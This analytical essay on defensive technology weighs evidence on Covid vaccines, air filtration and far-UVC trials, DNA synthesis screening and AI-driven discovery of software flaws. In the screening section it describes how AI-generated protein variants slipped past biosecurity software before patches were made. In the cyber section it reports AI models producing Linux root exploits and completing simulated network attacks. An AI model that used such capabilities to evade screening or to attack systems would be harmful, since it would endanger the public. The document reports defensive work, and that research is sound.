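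Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this, and their narrow statistical range of 19.1 to 20.4 million does not account for it. The model therefore probably overstates the deaths averted, although preventing some of those deaths without vaccines would have required longer closures, which vaccines also spared people. A weakness of Ioannidis's method is that his total rises or falls in proportion to the fatality rates he assumes. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports a third estimate, which covers 141 countries and puts the number of lives saved in eight months nearly as high as Ioannidis's total for four years.

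The number of lives saved by Covid vaccines is not known to within a factor of five. But even the lowest figure in Ioannidis's range is well over a million, enough to refute the claim that this technological fix did nothing. Vaccines have saved lives from other diseases too. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that routine vaccination prevented 154 million deaths over fifty years, most of them from measles.

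### Doses, trust and compulsion

By December 2021 about 69 per cent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, against less than 4 per cent in low-income countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing doses, had a year-end target of covering 20 per cent of people in the poorer countries it served, and the World Health Organization wanted 40 per cent in every country. Watson and colleagues report that some countries took a disproportionate share of the supply, that manufacturers broke their contracts with COVAX, and that doses arrived unpredictably and close to their expiry dates.

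They estimate that meeting the 40 per cent target would have saved about 600,000 more lives. That is only 3 per cent of their global total, but it would have more than doubled the number of lives saved in low-income countries. People still had to decide who should get the vaccine first, and even the aim of distribution is open to dispute. CIDRAP reports that the monetary value economists put on saving a life ranged from $60,000 in Afghanistan to $9.4 million in Switzerland, so a programme that maximised economic value would send its doses to very different places from one that counted every life equally.

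The open-source vaccines that Buterin supports would make supply less dependent on a few manufacturers than it was in 2021. But they would help least in places with few modern medical facilities to make them, and those places often had the fewest doses.

He also hopes that openness will earn trust. In *d/acc* he blames vaccine mandates and compulsory distancing for a political backlash that may last for decades, and he thinks proprietary vaccines make public trust harder to win. He offers no measurements for either claim. Pielke points to a difficulty that openness would not remove. When a vaccine succeeds, people stop seeing the disease it prevents, so those who have never seen polio have to take its danger on trust.

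The estimates of lives saved give Buterin some support on compulsion. According to HealthDay (2025), about 90 per cent of the people saved in Ioannidis's estimate were aged 60 or over. Watson and colleagues attribute 79 per cent of the deaths averted to the direct protection of vaccinated people. A mandate for young adults could therefore save few of their own lives, so its justification depended mainly on how much it slowed the spread to others. That benefit was real but smaller than that of direct protection, and governments had to weigh it against the resentment compulsion caused.

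### Air cleaning outside the laboratory

Air cleaners remove particles from the air in real rooms as well as in test chambers. Hay and colleagues cite a manufacturer's test in which a HEPA unit removed more than 99 per cent of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes. *Classroom air quality in a randomized crossover trial* (Simona, Bartell and Vieira, 2025) compared classrooms in 17 Los Angeles schools and found 39.9 per cent less fine-particle pollution where the air cleaners had HEPA filters than where they had other filters.

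It is much harder to show that cleaner air means fewer infections. Banholzer and colleagues followed 38 pupils in two Swiss classes for seven weeks, with air cleaners running part of the time. *Air cleaners and respiratory infections in schools* reports a 77 per cent fall in particles, and 13 absences for respiratory infections with the cleaners against 22 without. The estimated risk of infection fell by 27 per cent, but with so few pupils the plausible range ran from a 56 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. Saliva tests detected viruses about as often with the cleaners as without. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* describes a larger randomised trial in 95 Italian classrooms, where air purifiers cut pollution by 28 per cent and absenteeism by 11 per cent. Some of those absences may have been unrelated to infection, since pollution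 also aggravates conditions such as asthma.

The evidence from care homes is more discouraging. For one winter, Hay and colleagues randomly assigned 91 English homes either to use portable HEPA filters in bedrooms and communal rooms or to carry on as usual. Staff recorded the symptoms of 1,158 residents every day. Residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter with filters and 1.04 without. After adjustment, the rate with filters was 0.92 times the rate without (95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33). In a smaller Australian trial, *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, 25 per cent of residents with purifiers had infections, compared with 34 per cent of those without, but chance could explain the difference.

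Hay and colleagues looked for reasons why the filters had made so little difference. The filters typically ran on 97 per cent of days, so neglect does not explain it. Covid precautions are also unlikely to explain it, because most of the data came from the third winter, when hardly any precautions except vaccination remained. Two better explanations are that the filters cleaned too little air, or that care-home infections spread mostly by touch and at close range. The bedroom units ran on their quietest setting and delivered 60 cubic metres of clean air an hour. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools*, the published version of the Swiss study, reports 840 for each classroom, although a classroom is far bigger and more crowded than a bedroom. The researchers doubt that residents would have accepted the noise and cold of stronger machines, so the result partly reflects how much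 filtering a care home would tolerate. The trial makes it very unlikely that filters used this way would halve infections in such homes, but a reduction of a quarter is still possible.

Ultraviolet light has a similar record. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, put conventional germicidal units in the communal areas of four Australian care facilities and alternated periods with them on and off over 110 weeks. Infections were 9 per cent less frequent with the units on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An unplanned analysis of the long-term trend showed a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 per cent. Both results suggest a modest benefit at best.

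A Danish trial of far-UVC lamps produced a much more striking result, but there are good reasons to distrust it. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten care homes without lamps, one with lamps in its common rooms, and one with lamps in its common rooms and bedrooms. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88 per cent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. The home with more lamps had only 31 per cent fewer, and the uncertainty was large enough that the lamps might have made no difference there. The researchers did not choose the homes at random, and the home with the better result cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other home with lamps cleaned them weekly. The paper also lists the lamps' manufacturer among its authors' affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues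 call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

*Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a planned three-year trial that will compare far-UVC lamps with identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light, so that staff cannot know which residents have the real ones. Far-UVC has good laboratory results, but it will remain only promising until such trials are complete.

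### The arithmetic of 2042

In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines how these defences might work together in 2042. A dangerous new virus may have reached the reader's city. Scientists sequenced its genome yesterday, and pocket air testers can already detect it after a software update. Instructions for making a vaccine should be ready within weeks. Most people do nothing at first and rely on filtered air. About 60 per cent then wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Two months later the pandemic has disappeared, although simulations suggest that it might have been five times worse than Covid.

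The story depends on R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. A simple version of the scenario is

R = R0 × (1 − a) × (1 − c × e)

where R0 is the value of R without any precautions, a is the cut in transmission from clean air, c is the share of people who follow the protocol, and e is the cut in transmission from each person who does. Buterin supplies only the 60 per cent. The other values here are assumptions for the sake of illustration: R0 is 3, and clean air would halve transmission if every building had it. The table assumes that infections are spread evenly across buildings.

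| Buildings with clean air | Cut from clean air (a) | R before anyone follows the protocol | Value of e that brings R below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 1.5 | above about 0.56 |
| Half | 0.25 | 2.25 | above about 0.93 |
| A fifth | 0.1 | 2.7 | none |

If every building has clean air, people who follow the protocol have to cut their own transmission by a little more than half. Masks and staying at home might well achieve that if the testers give early warning. With clean air in half of all buildings, the protocol has to work almost perfectly. With clean air in a fifth, the epidemic keeps growing even if nobody who follows the protocol infects anyone, because R is still 2.7 × 0.4 = 1.08. The plan would also fail against a more contagious virus. If R0 were 6, R would be 1.2 even with clean air in every building and a perfect protocol.

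Clean air therefore reduces the need for cooperation but does not eliminate it. The protocol would have to remove two-thirds of all transmission without clean air, but only one-third with clean air everywhere. This makes clean air a technological fix in Weinberg's weaker sense. It is valuable because people can all breathe filtered air even if they cannot agree on masks.

The most doubtful estimate is that clean air would halve transmission. Suppose that 60 per cent of infections travel through the shared air of a room. Removing virus from the air twice as fast would prevent half of those, or 30 per cent of the total. Preventing half of all infections would require removing it six times as fast. If less than half of infections travel through shared air, no amount of clean air could halve the total. In randomised trials in care homes, the best estimates of the reduction in infections from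 filters and germicidal light are around 8 or 9 per cent. These figures do not translate directly into R, because residents also catch infections from visitors and staff, and a small reduction can add up over many rounds of transmission. Even with these caveats, a halving looks optimistic and still needs evidence.

### Who pays for the air

In this model, success depends heavily on how many buildings have clean air, which is mostly up to their owners. Hay and colleagues put the cost of 15 filters at £10,275 per care home over five years, or about £2,000 a year. If a better filter did prevent infections, the owner would gain from fewer staff absences, but the health service would save on hospital bills, and fewer infections would spread to people outside the building. An owner who counts only the reduced absences may decide against the filters even if they are well worth the money to society.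 Landlords have even less reason to buy them when tenants breathe the air, and it is hard to charge customers extra for clean air because they cannot see it.

Governments could require clean air as they require clean water, but existing standards do not go that far. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society that writes many ventilation standards, published Standard 241 for controlling infectious aerosols. It specifies how much clean air a building should supply per occupant when the risk of infection is high, and it counts filtered and disinfected air as well as outdoor air. It is binding only where a government or a contract adopts it. A Belgian law passed in 2022 on indoor air in places open to the public uses carbon dioxide as one of its measures. Carbon dioxide is cheap to measure and a good guide to ventilation, but filters do not remove it. In the Swiss classrooms, particles fell by 77 per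 cent while carbon dioxide stayed the same, so a rule based on carbon dioxide alone would give an owner no credit for installing a filter or a lamp.

Liability, which Buterin favours for AI, would not easily fill the gap, because people who catch influenza can seldom prove which building they caught it in. For public goods in general, he wants funding that does not give central planners control, and he has worked on two methods of allocating it.

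Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give £1 each, the project gets (100 × √1)² = £10,000, whereas a single donation of £100 gets it only £100. A matching fund pays the difference between the donations and the total, so many small donations bring in more than one large one, and no committee has to choose which projects to fund. Buterin accepts the common criticism that this becomes a popularity contest. Projects have to campaign, and those the public never sees, such as a small piece of software that many others rely on, may get nothing.

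He designed deep funding to correct this. It traces which projects contributed to the success of others and passes money back along those links. If a fund gave £100,000 to an open-source air cleaner, and jurors' comparisons implied that 30 per cent of its value came from a sensor design, the sensor's makers would receive £30,000. They might owe part of that to the programmers whose code they used. This could reward useful work that donors overlook, if the jurors and the AI models that extend their judgments are good at recognising it.

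Neither method raises the money it distributes. In the example of quadratic funding, the 100 donors supply 1 per cent of the money and somebody else must provide the other £9,900. A philanthropist might do that for the design of a better filter, which everyone can then copy. Fitting the filters is different, because each building needs its own and the costs recur every year. Hay and colleagues estimate that equipping every care home in England would cost up to £154 million over five years, and care homes are a small part of shared indoor space. Money on that scale is likely to come from taxes or from building owners who are legally required to spend it.

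## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening comes earlier than vaccines and clean air, which protect people once a pathogen is spreading. Companies that make synthetic DNA check what was ordered and who ordered it before shipping, to prevent anyone from buying the material for a dangerous virus or toxin. Software does much of the checking, and several good programs already exist. The protection they give depends on how many companies use them.

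### What suppliers sell and what they check

DNA stores instructions in long chains of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides. The human genome has around 3.2 billion of them, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, and its roughly 20,000 genes carry the instructions for the body's proteins. A biologist who needs a gene can send a file with its sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. Some laboratories make DNA themselves with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser.

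Researchers rely on commercial synthetic DNA to develop drugs and crops, but its dangers have been clear since 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces today's safeguards to that event. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

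Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes the usual screening procedure in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match alone does not prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to study dangerous organisms.

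AI makes both parts of this procedure more important. Chatbots may give advice to people who lack a biologist's training. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) cites a New York Times report that chatbots had given scientists instructions for making biological weapons. Other AI tools design proteins. These tools are valuable in medicine, but they can also produce an unfamiliar sequence that might act like a known toxin, and a comparison with known sequences could miss it. Both kinds of AI produce only information, and someone still has to turn it into physical material. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, therefore call DNA synthesis a key choke point.

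### Microsoft's stress test

The same team, led from Microsoft, tested whether the screening programs used by DNA suppliers would flag AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, the researchers used AI to write more than 75,000 variants, and the programs missed thousands of them.

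Four commercial DNA synthesis companies took part in testing and repairing the tools, according to the journal's summary on *The Paraphrase Project*, a page kept by Eric Horvitz, one of the authors. The developers updated their databases and adjusted their software. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

The 97 per cent applies only to the designs that most worried the researchers, not to all 75,000. The designs were computer predictions, and nobody knows how the proteins would behave in reality. Some of those that the software missed might be harmless, so the 3 per cent may overstate the danger. But the team tested the patch against the kind of design that had prompted it, and another design method might evade the software more often. One expert whom the Science Media Centre asked about the study pointed to the harder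 task of predicting dangerous proteins that do not exist yet.

The episode is still good evidence for technical defence. Researchers found a weakness, and competing companies helped fix it before the details were published. The software patch required no new laws and no change in behaviour from legitimate customers, but it protects only those who install it.

### The hundredth supplier

Screening is a weakest-link defence, so the least careful supplier determines the level of protection. Suppose 99 of 100 suppliers screen orders, and their software never makes a mistake. Someone who carelessly orders something dangerous from a supplier picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of going unnoticed. But a determined buyer will look for the one supplier that does not screen, and the other 99 then offer no protection.

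The table also includes the effect of software that misses 3 per cent of dangerous orders, a figure taken from the Microsoft study only for illustration. The last two columns give the chance that a single dangerous order gets through.

| Suppliers that screen | Share missed by their software | Order placed at random | Buyer who knows which supplier is lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 3% | 4.0% | 100% |
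| 99 of 100 | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

For careless orders, perfecting the screening software cuts the risk from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, while persuading the last supplier to screen orders cuts it only to 3 per cent. For a determined buyer, perfect software doesn't reduce the risk, while universal coverage cuts it from 100 per cent to 3 per cent. Governments worry mostly about determined buyers, so coverage matters more to them than another improvement in accuracy.

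The last column assumes that the buyer knows which supplier is lax. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants policies and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which companies might let an order through. This is one of its goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). By then it also wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

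If exactly 80 of 100 companies screened and 90 per cent of those passed the test, 72 would stop a dangerous order and 28 would not. Keeping buyers from knowing which companies would stop them helps, because it makes them behave more like the careless customer in the table. But even an order placed at random would have a 28 per cent chance of getting through, which is a high risk. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to see which companies are screening properly.

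### The law in November 2026

The United States has a binding screening rule only for those who take federal money. In April 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal funding for life-sciences research that recipients buy from suppliers that followed its screening framework. An executive order of 5 May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but the replacement arrived 15 months late.

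Companies meanwhile had to work with a standard that the government had promised to change. In July 2025, one firm, CATALOG, publicly declared in its *Bio Security Attestation* (2025) that it still complied with the old framework. Another change was due on 13 October 2026, when suppliers were to start flagging sequences based on what they do, whether or not they resemble a known danger. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that officials had still not issued the promised guidance eleven days before the deadline.

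The White House published its new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) explains the terms. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

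Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are free to buy elsewhere. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, 王 (2026) writes that Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy doubts, however, that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers.

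The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill covers every provider that sells to American customers and adds audits and adversarial testing, in which testers pose as attackers. The House has its own bill. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for a mandate in an open letter that GEN republished (2026). By mid-November Congress had passed neither bill, and NTI was hoping for a combined version early in the next Congress.

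The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025, with a chapter on preventing misuse that the Spanish biotechnology association AseBio (2026) has analysed. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes duties to screen and report that would apply across the Union and extend to benchtop machines. National rules now differ or do not exist, which raises companies' costs and weakens prevention, according to a text on the proposal from the Council of the EU. In September 2026 the Act was still going through the European Parliament, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Biotech Act má zastavit odliv firem z Evropy*. The position that member states agreed in June concerned a companion directive on modified micro-organisms and organ processing rather than the Act itself, according to National Law Review's *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026).

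Britain relies on voluntary guidance from October 2024. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would require laboratories to verify that customers are legitimate and to report warning signs. The newspaper adds that British rules would have limited effect unless other centres of gene synthesis also act.

Countries face the same weakest-link problem as companies. A large market may ease it without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if suppliers must screen in order to sell in the United States, foreign firms may adopt screening to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for firms that export widely. A supplier with no American customers would have no such incentive, so other governments would still have to act.

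### What software adds to a mandate

Critics of technological fixes could find plenty of support in the history of DNA screening. Suppliers have had screening software for about two decades, but not all of them have adopted it voluntarily. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, and Gammack warns that a company that skips it may win the business. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* explains that because the supplier bears the cost while society gets the security, even companies that value screening may come to invest too little in it. A law that applied to every competitor would change this incentive, whereas better detection does not.

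The claim that such fixes displace political action is weaker. Gammack is asking Congress to regulate his own industry, and NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market. Years of voluntary screening also gave legislators a working procedure to copy. The screening may have made a law seem less urgent, but nobody has shown that Congress would have acted sooner without it.

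Technology also makes the law easier to pass and to obey. Few suppliers could afford to have experts read every order, but software can pick out the few that need a closer look. The Common Mechanism, from the non-profit IBBIS, is a free and open-source screening tool. CATALOG uses it to screen its library of DNA components. Free tools matter most to small suppliers, which might otherwise oppose a mandate or go out of business because of it. Such tools also offer some protection against regulatory capture, a danger on Hopkins's list, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

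Another reason for customers to resist screening is that an order can reveal what a company is working on. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers a free service that uses cryptography to compare an order with a list of hazards without learning what the customer ordered. A government can therefore require screening without making companies show their research to an outside screener.

Regulators can also measure whether screening works by sending test orders and counting how many the suppliers catch. This is unusual for a defence against rare catastrophes. Under the new American policy, NIST will test both software and suppliers, whereas the old framework relied largely on companies' own declarations.

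### A defence that needs gatekeepers

Universal screening fits the defensive part of d/acc much better than the decentralised part, because it works by creating a point of control. NIST will maintain the American list of dangerous sequences and the method for adding to it, and flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop machines might have freed laboratories from central suppliers, but under the new rules they must get approval before printing DNA.

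Cryptography limits what the gatekeeper can see, but someone still decides which sequences go on the list. A careless or politically motivated agency could obstruct legitimate research, and a scientist in a small laboratory would have little power to object. Sentinel Bio tries to guard against some of this by making cheap, easy access for legitimate customers one of its goals for 2030.

Buterin could accept such a gatekeeper without giving up his principles, since he allows for government intervention where defensive technology is not enough. Screening is also far narrower than the universal surveillance he rejects, because it covers only orders for one kind of product. But it cannot work at full strength without the central control he wants to avoid.

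Defences that need no gatekeeper take effect after someone has released a pathogen. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and for preparing hospitals.

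## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI

A single careless supplier can undo DNA screening. Software has a similar weakness on a larger scale, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired computer to get into a network. AI can now find software flaws much faster than people can, and it can write many of the repairs. Buterin counts on better cyber defence to stop a hostile AI from hacking its way to power, but finding flaws helps only once the repairs reach the computers that need them.

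### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the computer's owner would not allow. A criminal who finds one will keep it secret and write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. A security researcher will normally tell the maintainers, who look after the program and may be a company's employees or a handful of volunteers. The maintainers check the report and write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. With open-source software, a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat often has to build the patch into its own version. The owner of each computer then installs the update or lets it install automatically.

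Researchers customarily publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The delay gives users time to update. Discovery and repair depend on the single best effort, since one good patch can serve every copy of a program, but the patch must be installed on every machine.

A researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported that a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, could let attackers take over some servers from the internet without logging in. The kernel's maintainers released a patch that changed four lines in mid-October 2026. On 31 October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable. Meanwhile, a security researcher had found about 2.1 million servers that accepted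 the relevant type of connection and had noticed what looked like attackers searching for them.

Anyone can read the kernel's code, so attackers can work out from a patch which flaw it repairs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article in which Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits. If he is right, keeping a flaw secret while distributors prepare their updates protects users less than it used to.

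### Proofs and sandboxes

In *d/acc*, Buterin also hopes that two techniques could make patches less urgent. One is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. The proof typically shows that for every input x satisfying a condition P, the program's output f(x) satisfies a condition Q, whereas testing checks only particular inputs.

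Suppose a bank specifies that a transfer must leave the total in all accounts unchanged. Its programmers could prove this for every possible transfer, and then no bug in the program could make money appear or vanish. But the program might still let a stranger move a customer's savings into his own account, because the total would stay the same. The proof would be correct but the specification incomplete, because nobody had thought to require that only an account's owner can order a transfer.

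Proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's secrets even if neither contained a mistake. Proofs also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a caller who pretends to work in the IT department.

The other obstacle is the amount of work proofs require. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, after roughly 20 person-years of work. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, 2026). AI may greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, and a simple program can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People would still have to write the specification. For now, proofs seem most promising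 for small, critical components such as cryptographic code.

Sandboxing confines a program so that a flaw in it does not expose the rest of the computer. Web browsers do this with the pages they open. But sandboxes can have flaws too. Researchers at OpenAI found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. An attacker could combine them to escape one of V8's sandboxes. Still, an attack that needs two flaws is harder than an attack that needs one, even if nobody knows in advance which flaws exist.

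### What AI found and what people repaired

The cleanest measurements come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the American military's research agency, concluded in August 2025. The organisers had planted flaws in real software, so they knew how many there were. Seven teams entered systems that worked without human help. Together these found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A year earlier, systems had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. These are combined totals, so no single system necessarily did as well. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152.

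The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists patches for 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs but none for the six in C programs. The numbers are small, but the difference matters because most of the Linux kernel is written in C.

The models of 2026 are far more capable. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to a group of defenders that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. By Anthropic's count, the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

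Progress was slower in open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's totals as of May, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones in November.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
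| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled. Some of those reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. About 30,000 more candidate flaws had not reached maintainers, largely because people have to check them first.

The security firm VulnCheck gives a lower count of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every patch Anthropic knows of. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it too has a commercial interest, but it also collected its own evidence. It traced 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic and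 found that attackers had exploited only two of the flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because attackers exploit few flaws of any origin, and finding flaws early is meant to prevent exploitation.

VulnCheck's figures on quality are more troubling. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Maintainers can ask to receive the scanner's reports before anyone else has checked them, which saves Anthropic's reviewers time but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

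Maintainers have little time to spare. OpenSSL's security team went from receiving about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, complained that researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. To explain why the extra work is hard to absorb, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 per cent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90 per cent of the code added in a year.

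Companies that repair their own code move faster. The scanner in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, had covered more than 30,000 codebases by June. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had marked more than 500,000 as fixed. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these totals, but Microsoft's public releases also suggest that repair is speeding up. Hackaday reports that the company had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Unlike a volunteer project, Microsoft employs the people who write its patches and can send them straight to its customers.

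### The same tools in attackers' hands

In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to look for security flaws in the Linux kernel. AI agents picked out the parts that an ordinary user can reach and found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them and then tried to write exploits. They identified 948 distinct flaws through which an ordinary user could take full control of the machine, at a cost of $1,279 per flaw. The system also drafted a patch for each one, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*.

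An attacker could have used the same system to find the flaws without patching them. Hackers at the Pwn2Own competition have earned $20,000 for a single flaw of this kind.

Ten days after the start, kernel developers had patched 61 such flaws, prepared patches for 43 and begun publicly discussing 299. Help Net Security counts these among the 948, but Hackaday describes them as separate flaws that other contributors patched. If Hackaday is right, the figures show that kernel developers work fast, but not how fast they acted on OpenAI's reports.

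The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks. According to Anthropic, the institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulations from start to finish. One simulation, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in seven of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, and OpenAI published the comparison itself. A simulation also cannot show how well a model would do against a company whose staff are watching for intruders. The trend is still clear enough for defenders to plan on much faster attacks.

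Restricted access is supposed to give defenders a head start. That lasts only until somebody else has an equally good model, which Anthropic expected to happen soon, and it helps only if people repair flaws in the meantime. It also lets a company decide who counts as a defender, which conflicts with Buterin's wish to spread power. The companies have tried to widen access, and a small project can now get help, but only on terms that one of them sets. By August, Anthropic's business customers could have its Mythos 5 model scan their code and receive the results without using the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access.

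### Counting the days of exposure

Once a flaw is public, a computer is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day its owner installs the patch. If attackers need A days and the owner needs I days, the exposure lasts I − A days, or zero if the owner is quicker. The times in the table are assumptions.

| Attackers' time (A) | Owner's time (I) | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
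| 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 29 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

If AI cuts the time attackers need from 20 days to 1, exposure almost triples even if the owner is no slower. Automatic installation within 2 days brings exposure below its original level.

Not every machine can update automatically, however. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and attackers can exploit a flaw one day after its patch is released. If 900 computers install the patch after 2 days, they contribute 900 computer-days of exposure. Another 80 take 30 days and contribute 2,320. The last 20 are too old to receive a patch and contribute 7,280 over a year. These 20 machines are 2 per cent of the total but account for 69 per cent of the exposure. Patching the first 900 instantly would reduce the total exposure by less than 9 per cent.

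The table also leaves out the time before a patch exists. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. An attacker may find the same flaw in those two weeks, which has become more likely now that both sides use similar tools. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has several times seen AI tools identify a flaw that a different researcher then discovered independently. It now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

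Long delays in installing patches have caused serious damage before. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry attack used that flaw on 12 May, 59 days later, and disrupted hospitals across England. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows for which the patch had been available since March.

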